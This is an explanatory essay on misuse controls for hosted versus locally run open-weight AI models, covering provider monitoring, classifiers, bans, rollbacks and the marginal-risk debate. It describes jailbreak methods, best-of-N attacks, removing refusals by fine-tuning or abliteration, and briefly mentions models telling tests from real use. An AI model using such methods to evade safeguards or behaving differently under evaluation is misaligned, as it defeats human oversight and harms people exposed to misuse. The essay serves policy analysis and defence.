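# What is lost when no provider can monitor, ban or patch: misuse controls for hosted and locally run AI models

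## What a provider can do after release, and what ends when the model runs elsewhere

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. With a hosted model, a company keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people send requests over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. With an open-weight model, the company puts the weights online for anyone to download. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba are prominent developers of open-weight models, and OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines openness by the availability of the weights alone, so a model counts as open even if its developer keeps the training data and code private and restricts how the model may be used.

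For misuse, the important difference is the route a request takes. Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's systems, so long after release the provider can still monitor traffic, block requests, ban users, fix weaknesses and withdraw the model. These are provider controls. A locally run model is an open-weight model running on hardware its user controls, and no outside party handles its requests. Third-party hosts fall in between. They are companies that charge users for access to open-weight models developed by others.

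Hardly anyone disputes that local use removes the provider's controls, but people disagree about how much harm follows. The disagreement is partly about marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. It is also about displacement, where a blocked misuser moves to another account, provider or model. If banned users simply resume elsewhere, bans prevent little harm, so losing the ability to ban adds little. A third issue is downstream detection, which means spotting misuse where its product turns up, such as in a mailbox, a social network or a payment system. For example, a spam filter can catch a fraudulent email whichever model wrote it.

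### One request through a hosted service

Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot for an imitation of a bank's login page and a batch of emails to lure the bank's customers to it.

Using a hosted model requires an account. Anthropic has defences against fraudulent sign-ups, and its *Safeguards* help index lists identity verification, age checks and a separate verification programme for cybersecurity work. A provider can also set a rate limit, which caps how many requests an account may send in a given time. Often, however, the account belongs to a business that has built its own app on the model, so the provider knows the business but not the person typing. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that these businesses give each user an ID and send it to Anthropic in scrambled form, so that Anthropic can trace a violation to one user, but businesses can choose not to send it.

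Next the text reaches the safety classifiers, which are automated filters separate from the main model. They can flag or block a request or an answer that appears to break the usage policy, the provider's rules on what people may do with its model. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are Claude models, prompted or specially trained for the job, and several can run at once, each looking for one type of harm. When a classifier detects a possible attempt at spam or malware, Anthropic can steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the user's message. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the model from answering at all.

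Then the model processes the request. Refusal training, which the developer carries out before release, makes the model decline harmful requests, so a blunt demand for a fake bank page might well fail. An input that gets the model to answer anyway is called a jailbreak. The methods Bengio and colleagues list include writing the request in Morse code, writing it in a language that is scarce in the training data, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions for separate conversations. Our fraudster could use the last method by asking for a generic login form in one conversation and a polite email about account security in another. Many current models resist most of these methods, but people keep finding new ones.

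A classifier can also check the model's answer, which helps when a harmless-looking request produces an answer that looks harmful. All these filters are imperfect, especially against attacks designed to defeat them.

Whatever gets through usually leaves a record. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days on traffic through its API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model. The logs may contain the prompt, the answer and the classifiers' results. According to Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring documentation, Google may log prompts for up to 90 days when its classifiers detect suspicious activity, and authorised employees may then read the flagged prompts.

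The record matters because much misuse can't be recognised from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also become apparent only across many requests. Anthropic therefore summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for signs of misuse at the account level. Its investigators also look for unusual spikes in activity and compare their findings with outside reports and discussions on hacker forums. An account that requests two hundred pairs of login forms and reassuring emails for thirty different banks looks suspicious, even though any one pair would look like ordinary web work.

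Banks and hospitals, however, are especially reluctant to have these logs kept. Both companies have let approved business customers opt for zero data retention, which means the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. Each request from these customers is still checked, but no one can later connect one request with another, so even a hosted provider can monitor some customers far less closely than others. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable class of models, which many regulated firms found hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise: the customer keeps the logs in its own cloud storage, automated systems search them for patterns, and the customer's staff receive the alerts, so Anthropic's employees don't need to read anything. Until that system is ready, eligible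 customers may use the models with no retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar design, except that OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can act on it.

As a last step, Anthropic can act on the account by warning the user, switching off a single tool or closing the account. It built the option to switch off a single tool for the feature that lets Claude operate a computer, after tests suggested the feature could increase spam. Bans are routine. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic reports 52,000 appeals from banned users and 1,700 successful appeals.

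### The same request on the user's own machine

The same person could download gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this model runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. The larger gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre graphics processor.

When a model runs on the user's own machine, there is no sign-up, no account to close, and no rate limit beyond the machine's speed. No classifier checks the prompt unless the user installs one. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think it worthwhile for developers to ship filters with the weights, but add that anyone with access to the model can trivially switch them off. Any log is stored on the user's own disk, and nobody reviews it.

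When a model runs outside the provider's systems, the only safeguards it retains from the provider are those trained into its weights. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to refuse illicit requests and resist jailbreaks, and it filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the training data. An unmodified copy may therefore refuse to write the fake bank page, just as the hosted model might. But the user can try repeated jailbreaks without anyone tracking the attempts, and can also alter the model. Further training can remove its refusal training, and Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that have already been trained to drop their safeguards.

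Some providers also let customers further train hosted models, and researchers have used this to remove safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that hosted models still differ from locally run ones, because the provider can detect the attempt on its own service and revoke access to the resulting model.

OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could train the models to stop refusing harmful requests, or train them directly for harm, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. It also warns businesses building on gpt-oss that some of them will need extra safeguards to match those around OpenAI's hosted models. Fraudsters have no reason to add these safeguards, unlike a business with customers and a reputation.

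### Seeing, acting on a user, changing the model

According to Toh and Jain, a developer that hosts its model can monitor usage, impose rate limits, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. It can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. A provider can have some of these powers without the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

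When a model runs elsewhere, its provider can no longer see what users do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that once people have the weights, they can copy, modify and redistribute the model beyond its developer's visibility. The provider loses the chance to catch particular offenders, and research suffers too. Casper and colleagues note that researchers struggle to track where open-weight models spread and what effects they have, which makes it hard to weigh harms against benefits or to find good points at which to intervene. The evidence is also skewed, because a provider that catches someone misusing its hosted model can publish the case, while nobody is in a position to compile the same record for local models. A shortage of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that local misuse is rare.

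Acting against a particular user requires some hold on that person, such as an account, a payment card or a verified identity. A provider can have this hold while seeing very little of what the user does. It can cap an account's requests without reading them, or close the account after a tip from the police. Conversely, an investigator watching a hacker forum may learn that its members are sharing a modified open-weight model but have no way to take it from them.

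A provider can change a hosted model for everyone without knowing anything about any user. A patch is a change made after release to close a known weakness in a model or its filters, and on a hosted service it also stops misusers the provider never noticed. A rollback replaces a released version with an earlier one for all users, as OpenAI did with an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. A provider can also withdraw a service, as OpenAI did when it shut down its interface for generating video on September 24, 2026. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o rollback with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have taken back. That model was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest public library of model weights. Bengio and colleagues regard removal from such sites as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but motivated people can still find a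 copy elsewhere. A developer can publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone adopt it. Supporters of openness also accept that releasing weights is irreversible, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* does.

Which loss matters most depends on the misuse. If a single answer is enough to cause harm, reviewing logs or banning the user afterwards is too late, and the useful controls are a filter that runs during the request and any patch made before it. Log reviews and bans are far more effective against a fraud operation that sends thousands of requests over several months.

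### Four settings

Between the developer's own service and the laptop lie two arrangements in which another company answers the requests.

One is resale, in which cloud companies offer closed models from their own data centres under agreements with the developers. Most of the ability to monitor use then passes to the reseller. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes the terms at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps the traffic that classifiers flag for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it generally keeps all traffic, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. AWS does not share these records with the developers, but it can suspend a customer's access itself. Google Cloud gives developers more access. It logs every prompt and answer for the outside models that it designates as advanced, unless a customer has won an exemption,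 and both Google and the developers run automated tools over the logs. Customers who want Fable 5 must agree to share the data with Anthropic. Microsoft says that only customers who meet its requirements can apply to loosen the filters or abuse monitoring on the models it sells through its cloud.

The other arrangement is third-party hosting of open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) assigns customer checks and usage monitoring to distribution platforms and downstream deployers, since users no longer reach the model through the developer. These companies can do much of what a developer does on its own service, but their defaults are often lighter. AWS exempts gpt-oss from the retention it applies to OpenAI's closed models, and Google Cloud doesn't log prompts for open models unless someone turns logging on.

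The table sets out who holds each control in each setting.

| Control | Developer's own service | Resale through a cloud company | Third-party host of open weights | User's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Developer | Cloud company, usually on a business and not its end users | Host, if it chooses | None |
| Rate limits | Developer | Cloud company | Host | Only the speed of the machine |
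| Filters | Developer, on requests and answers | Cloud company, developer or both | Host, if it chooses; sometimes the customer decides | Only what the user installs, and the user can remove it |
| Logging | Developer, with exemptions for some business customers | Cloud company, which sometimes shares with the developer | Host; often off by default | Only the user's own records |
| Bans | Developer closes the account | Cloud company suspends access | Host closes the account; the user can still download the weights | None |
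| Patches | Developer, for all users at once | Developer supplies the fix, cloud company deploys it | Host, for its own service only | Only if the user installs them |
| Rollback | Developer, for all users at once | Developer and cloud company together | Host, for its own service only | User picks the version |
| Withdrawal | Developer ends the service | Developer or cloud company ends the offer | Host stops serving; other copies remain | Impossible for copies already downloaded |

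The column for third-party hosts matters because much open-weight use goes through them, although people often use "open-weight" as if it meant "unmonitored". Mozilla estimated in its 2026 *State of Open Source AI* report that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use. Some of the hosted traffic is visible at OpenRouter, an online service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. When Aubakirova and Midha (2025) studied it in *State of AI*, OpenRouter served more than 5 million developers and connected them to over 60 providers. By June 2026, open-weight models made up 69.1% of one week's volume there, according to Tunguz (2026) in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, counting only traffic that he could attribute to a named model. OpenRouter's traffic does not include models running privately on people's laptops.

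The reason is mostly convenience. Developers surveyed by SlashData, a research firm, complained about having to deploy, scale and maintain open models and pay for the infrastructure, all of which a hosted service handles. None of these figures shows what share of open-weight use is local, though. A router counts only the requests sent through it, and local use doesn't go through a router.

Providers do not necessarily monitor how their closed models are used. They have no logs to review for businesses with zero data retention, and Google by default does not log prompts to its ordinary models from customers who have signed its negotiated master agreement. A provider can also lose control of a closed model entirely if someone steals the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

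Open weights let users choose where a model runs. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes several options. A customer can call a model that Microsoft hosts, with content filters if someone has enabled them, or put the weights on rented virtual machines and manage those machines themselves. Where the catalogue allows it, the customer can also download the model and run it anywhere, and Microsoft then holds them responsible for what happens to the data.

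## The view that the loss is serious

People who think the loss of provider controls is serious don't all argue the same way, but the strongest version of their case has five premises:

1. Refusal training alone does not hold against a determined user.
2. On a hosted model, provider controls supply much of the protection that refusals fail to give.
3. Those controls vanish for every copy of the weights that someone downloads.
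4. For the gravest harms, nobody else can take the provider's place.
5. The developer cannot undo the release.

If all five are true, a developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model creates a risk that it could have kept lower and cannot later reduce. The argument has little force against releasing a model too weak to help with anything terrible, and its proponents generally agree. Toh and Jain accept open release for low-capability systems because even an altered copy can do only limited damage. In a statement that Anthropic published on July 27, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

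### Refusals and the second line of defence

On a hosted model, a determined user has to find a jailbreak. Bengio and colleagues write that developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers tend to stay ahead. One crowd-sourcing project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

A user who has the weights can remove a model's refusals directly. The biosecurity explainer *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* states that refusal training changes how a model behaves but not what it knows. A model that learned virology from its training data still has that knowledge after it learns to decline questions about it. A process called abliteration removes the refusals and leaves the knowledge in place. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model, one of Meta's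 open-weight models, for under $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues write that anyone can undo the safeguards of any model with enough further training on enough data, so a defence can at best make the work onerous.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei says that all models can be jailbroken, and gives this as the reason Anthropic added a classifier in mid-2025 that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons. Anthropic's classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of answering requests on some models, which suggests that the company does not trust refusals alone. Amodei reports that the classifiers have generally held up well, even against sophisticated attacks. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded. They see progress in combining several layers of safeguards but find that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

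This protection is also voluntary. Amodei worries that companies will drop their classifiers to save money, since no rule required them to keep any when he wrote. A developer that never ran a classifier or reviewed its logs gives up much less by publishing its weights, so the premise about provider controls applies mainly to careful providers.

### Beyond the downloaded copy

Toh and Jain point out that a developer tests one model before release, but the people who download it then retrain it, merge it with other models or build it into software agents. The original test results are a poor guide to how these derivatives behave, and there is no mechanism for testing them before people use them.

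Open-weight models can also put hosted models at risk. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. Searching for them on a closed model alone would be harder, because its provider may be monitoring its use.

A release that can't be undone makes every other mistake more serious. The developer has to judge the model's safety correctly before release, and the available tests don't make that easy. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers can miss dangerous capabilities. Casper and colleagues add that a small amount of further training, or letting a model reason in repeated steps, can make it significantly more capable than advertised. A model that was safe when tested may therefore be unsafe after other people have spent a year improving it.

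Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one over successive releases.

### Who else could stop a biological attack

The claim that nobody can replace the provider is the most ambitious of the five, and Amodei defends it mainly for biology. One alternative is for companies that make DNA to order to screen their orders. Someone trying to build a virus may need to buy genetic material, and a company that screens could refuse to sell it. Amodei supports making screening compulsory, but notes that the United States had no federal requirement for it when he wrote. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Even if the law required screening, he would use it to complement safeguards on AI models, not to replace them.

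Defenders would be at a disadvantage after an attack because a contagious agent spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly across whole populations. Anthropic's July statement cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of how defence can take years even when things go well. Amodei wants better air purification, early-warning systems and faster vaccines, but expects prevention to remain the main defence until technology reduces the attacker's advantage.

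Bengio and colleagues make the weaker claim that society's defences against AI-related harm are uneven and largely untested, with little concrete evidence about how well most of them work. That is a good reason not to count on a replacement for the provider, but it doesn't show that none can exist.

### One success or thousands

How strong the argument is depends heavily on how often a misuser needs to succeed.

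Amodei observes that people with the skill to release a plague are usually highly educated and have a lot to lose, while the disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill or discipline. This mismatch has protected everyone else. Amodei fears that AI could end it by guiding an average person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support guides someone through fixing a computer. The people who would want such help may be extremely rare, but the motive "only has to materialize once" for a mass-casualty attack to occur.

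Fraud works differently from biological misuse. A phishing operation sends thousands of messages and profits from the few that succeed. The total harm is roughly the number of successes multiplied by the average loss, so a control that stops half the attempts prevents about half the harm, and losing the control would allow that harm again. Each message also gives an email provider or a bank another chance to detect the fraud, so the claim that nobody else can step in is much weaker for fraud than for biology.

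Suppose, for illustration, that a filter stops 99 of every 100 attempts. A fraudster who tries 10,000 times gets about 100 through, so the filter has prevented nearly all the harm. But someone who needs only one success and can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The filter is poor protection against that person unless something also limits the number of attempts. If the provider closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a banned user may come back under another name, so the true benefit of a ban is smaller. But someone running a model on their own machine faces neither the filter nor the limit.

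An attacker who needs only one success may still need many answers from the model. If building a weapon takes months of troubleshooting, as Amodei expects, a provider that connects requests over time has many chances to intervene before anyone is hurt. For this kind of misuse, losing the logs could matter as much as losing the filter.

Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between. AI-led attacks have already happened, including large-scale espionage by states. But Amodei thinks such attacks are much less likely to kill people, and he sees some hope that defenders can keep up if they invest enough.

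A harm that happens repeatedly can still be serious and hard to catch in time. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Each image is a harm in itself, and a platform that later removes it has not prevented its creation.

### What Amodei and the others conclude

Amodei wrote the July statement during a political fight over open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the fight began with the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published by Microsoft that urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Anthropic, which sells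 access to closed models, did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

In Anthropic's statement, Amodei denies ever advocating a ban. Officials were reportedly considering a measure that would have stopped American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He argues that this would do nothing about misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Misuse is his second concern. His first is that an authoritarian government could build more powerful models than the United States has, which could happen whether or not anyone publishes the weights.

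On misuse, Amodei writes that open weights are very hard to guard or monitor and that nobody can withdraw them. From this he concludes only that they "potentially" carry a higher risk than closed models. He thinks that whether they do, and whether developers can reduce that risk, should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also rejects the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

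The testing Amodei proposes would have to be global and include China, a demanding condition that he acknowledges. If a release can't be undone, one country that skips the tests can defeat their purpose for everyone. He thinks cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing them.

Two months earlier, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, stated without the qualifier "potentially" that once a model is open-weight, people can remove its safeguards, which makes it available to any state or non-state actor for malicious purposes.

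Anthropic's commercial interest is a fair reason to look closely at its conclusions, but much of the argument doesn't rely on Anthropic's claims. Casper and colleagues, whose co-authors include a researcher at Hugging Face, are just as definite about how releasing a model removes the developer's control. But they call it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, and they want a future with both, partly because closed models can hinder science and concentrate power. Bengio and colleagues also explain how release removes control, but they recommend no specific policy. Toh and Jain go furthest and would not allow public downloads of the most capable models.

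### What could turn out to be false

A developer almost certainly cannot enforce its controls on a downloaded copy of its model or recall that copy. The argument's other premises are empirical claims that evidence could overturn.

Downloadable models may come to carry protections other than refusals. If a developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data, the model has less dangerous knowledge for a user to unlock. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* describes an experiment with fairly small models in which this protection largely survived extensive retraining on the missing subject, though the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. If such methods work on much larger models, developers could offset part of the loss before release.

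Provider controls may also be less effective than their defenders believe. If skilled attackers get past classifiers about as easily as they get past refusals, or if banned users return the next day, then someone running a model locally avoids few effective controls. Other institutions could also be better at stopping misuse than Amodei expects, especially when it has to pass through a supplier, an email service or a bank.

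The five premises also leave two assumptions unstated. One is that the open-weight model gives misusers something they couldn't already get elsewhere, which people who emphasise marginal risk dispute. The other is that dangerous people would use it. Amodei says the best objection to his own fears about biology is the gap between what a model makes possible and what bad actors do. Many violent people may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, and may not want to use a disease that is hard to aim and could infect them too. He would even bet that an attack won't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible. But he considers this weak protection over several years and millions of people, particularly against ideologically motivated terrorists, who have shown that they will spend a long time preparing an attack.

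## The view that the loss matters little

People who think the loss matters little accept that a developer can't control a downloaded model, but they deny that this makes misuse much worse. They argue that only the risk a release adds, its marginal risk, should count against it. Hosted services also let some misuse through, so a downloadable model should be compared with an imperfect service. For most misuse, getting text out of a model is the easy part, and other people have a chance to intervene in the later steps. A model often can't tell from a request whether the person asking means harm. They also argue that leaving advanced AI under the control of a few companies creates its own dangers.

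Researchers developed most of this view in 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open-weight model. Some of their factual claims are now out of date.

### Compared with what

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 co-authors, most of them academics, set out a method for judging marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. For each type of misuse, an analyst should:

1. describe the threat, including who the misusers are and what resources they have;
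2. establish how much of this harm occurs without open models;
3. establish how well existing defences work;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the harm;
5. ask how easily defences could adapt;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" scored seven earlier studies on how fully they assessed the risk that open models add beyond existing technology, and found six incomplete. The paper stressed that this didn't make the studies wrong, but that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models increase risk.

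Assessing added risk doesn't always support the case for openness. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues rated the added risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had free tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They rated it as considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and such images had already harmed people.

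They also warned against assuming that a hosted model is safe. Users can jailbreak it, and some misuse looks legitimate even to a provider that reads every request, since someone looking for software flaws may plan to fix them or to exploit them. But controls that miss some misuse can still do some good.

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than with other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. After receiving 332 public comments, the agency concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. It also saw a problem with waiting, because researchers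 mostly study models that are already out, so evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive only after its release.

### What a model can't know

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that malicious intent often doesn't show in what a model is asked to write. A phishing email might only remind someone of a deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which isn't part of the model's input, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. Similarly, most of the questions someone would ask while making a biological weapon are ordinary questions about biology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output.

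Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also listed intimate images of adults made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model can't know who has consented. Many developers block all nudes anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that is worthwhile, whereas blocking all emails would be absurd. So refusal can make sense even when a model can't judge intent, if refusing the innocent requests does little harm. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, objected more broadly that some safety measures belong in the model and others elsewhere, and that blanket statements either way don't help.

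The argument about intent is strong against refusal training, which relies on the model to judge a request from the text it is given, but much weaker against the controls that disappear when a model runs locally. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the ability to monitor requests and identify misuse afterwards a notable potential advantage of closed models, and a far easier technical problem than making the model itself safe. The prospect of a ban or prosecution may also deter some people. They suggest requiring everyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. In 2024 they lacked reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little.

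### Phishing, step by step

One of the seven studies that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues scored was a 2023 paper by Hazell on phishing emails tailored to their targets. It did well on the first step, identifying the threat, which was an unskilled fraudster who plans a campaign and has a language model write the emails.

The second step is to ask how much phishing there would be without open models. Hazell described some successful scams but not the total harm they caused. Three years later, Bengio and colleagues still found only limited systematic data on how common and severe AI-assisted scams are. Also, no one can now observe a world without open-weight models.

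For the third step, an analyst needs to know how often phishing gets past the filters in email services and operating systems, and whether AI-written messages get through more often than human ones. Hazell's paper includes little about this. An email company can count the messages it blocks, but it generally can't tell which model wrote them, let alone whether that model was running on the sender's own machine.

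The fourth step, evidence of added harm, can be written as a short calculation. Suppose N fraudsters would use a hosted model if they couldn't run one locally. The provider would stop a share s of them, and a share r of those stopped would carry on by other means, such as a different service or their own writing. Local models then allow N × s × (1 − r) campaigns that would otherwise have ended. With 1,000 fraudsters, that is 100 extra campaigns if the provider stops half and 80% of those carry on, and 720 if it stops 90% and only 20% carry on. The total harm is the number of extra campaigns times the average loss per campaign after filtering, plus the harm from fraudsters who send more email because no one limits them.

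Anyone who says the loss matters little for phishing is assuming that providers ban only a small share of fraudsters (s), that a large share of those banned switch to local models (r), or that filters keep the losses from phishing small. Providers don't know s, because they can count the accounts they ban but not the fraudsters they miss. Nobody knows r either, because a banned fraudster who switches to a local model disappears from every provider's logs.

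The fifth step is to assess how easily defences could adapt. Hazell discussed AI-based filters but not how robust they would be. The sixth is to state assumptions, and an important one here is that the difficulty of writing convincing emails was holding fraudsters back. If they could already produce such text easily, open models change little. NTIA, however, thought that help with phishing and similar deception might be the most significant way open weights assist cyberattackers in the near term.

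### Control in few hands

The best-known recent statement of this view is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter of July 24, 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia and Microsoft led the group behind it. The letter had 235 signatories in early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and a list Microsoft published later that month has more than 270 companies and organisations.

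The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry real risks, but argue that closed models aren't inherently safe either, because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They therefore ask for protections tied to demonstrated harms.

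Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or hosting for open models, although Google and OpenAI offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes. The letter contains no data on misuse and relies heavily on the record of open-source software, where outside scrutiny has helped make programs more secure. That comparison works for flaws that users want fixed, but it works badly for missing safeguards, because users such as fraudsters don't want them added.

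The worry about concentrated power doesn't depend on the letter, though. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues object that the developers of closed models decide on their own what the models may do, and that when many products depend on the same model, one fault can affect them all. It is uncertain whether open weights solve these problems. The same researchers doubted that open models would make the chip market less concentrated, and the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the effect of open releases on market concentration a key gap in the evidence. This premise is about the drawbacks of keeping control, so it could be entirely right even if open weights caused a great deal of misuse.

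### Stronger models

In 2024 NTIA wrote that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

Events in 2026 also cast doubt on the low rating for software flaws. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that the balance wouldn't shift dramatically. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with very strong hacking abilities. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated.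 Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep these abilities from malicious users.

Critics of tighter control mostly responded by emphasising defence. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that restricting open models could leave defenders less prepared. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that trying to keep models from bad actors may draw money and attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. Toner had already rejected a strategy of tracking chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into models in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that this strategy, if seriously enforced, would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

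In 2024, proponents of this view argued that open models added little risk, or that nobody had shown otherwise. Now they often argue that the added risk may be large but that withholding weights won't contain it for long. If so, restrictions mainly delay the risk. *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that closed models lead open ones by about six months. It considers that lead a useful warning of an AI takeover, but finds human misuse more troubling.

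Not all developers of open models think the loss matters little. Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights, co-wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which concludes that the same dangerous ability is more likely to lead to unchecked misuse in an open-weight model. The framework therefore recommends that developers of such models set more cautious limits before release.

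### A baseline that keeps rising

A serious objection to the marginal-risk method is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every new model raises the risk of some harm by 5% over what is already available, and developers accept any increase under 10%. Every release passes, yet after 15 of them the risk has more than doubled. The second release would have failed if developers had measured the increase from a fixed starting point.

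*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers have often not specified which baseline they use.

OpenAI assessed gpt-oss against a baseline that included existing AI models. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company gave more weight than usual to the harm the model would add to existing technology because it could do so little after release. It compared gpt-oss with closed models and with open ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes basing open release decisions on comparisons with earlier open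 releases, which it calls a slippery slope. *Marginal Risk is BS* adds that a developer can shrink the marginal risk of each release by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1% a month together add about 10%.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, allowed themselves to relax safeguards in some circumstances if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Relaxing them leaves total misuse unchanged only if misusers know about the rival model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions, and note that moving from a closed model to an open one may be relatively hard. A hosted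 provider that drops its safeguards because open models exist could therefore still cause extra harm.

Defenders of the method can reply that the two baselines serve different purposes. Someone deciding whether to block one release needs the moving baseline, because the effect of blocking it depends on what misusers can already download. Judging whether society faces too much risk requires a fixed baseline. NTIA used the moving baseline for the first purpose, while warning that equally unsafe models elsewhere don't make it wise to release another. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues never offered their six steps as a complete rule for release decisions, since the steps don't weigh benefits or cover unforeseen risks. This reply answers the objection to the method, but the objection still applies to a developer who uses only the moving baseline.

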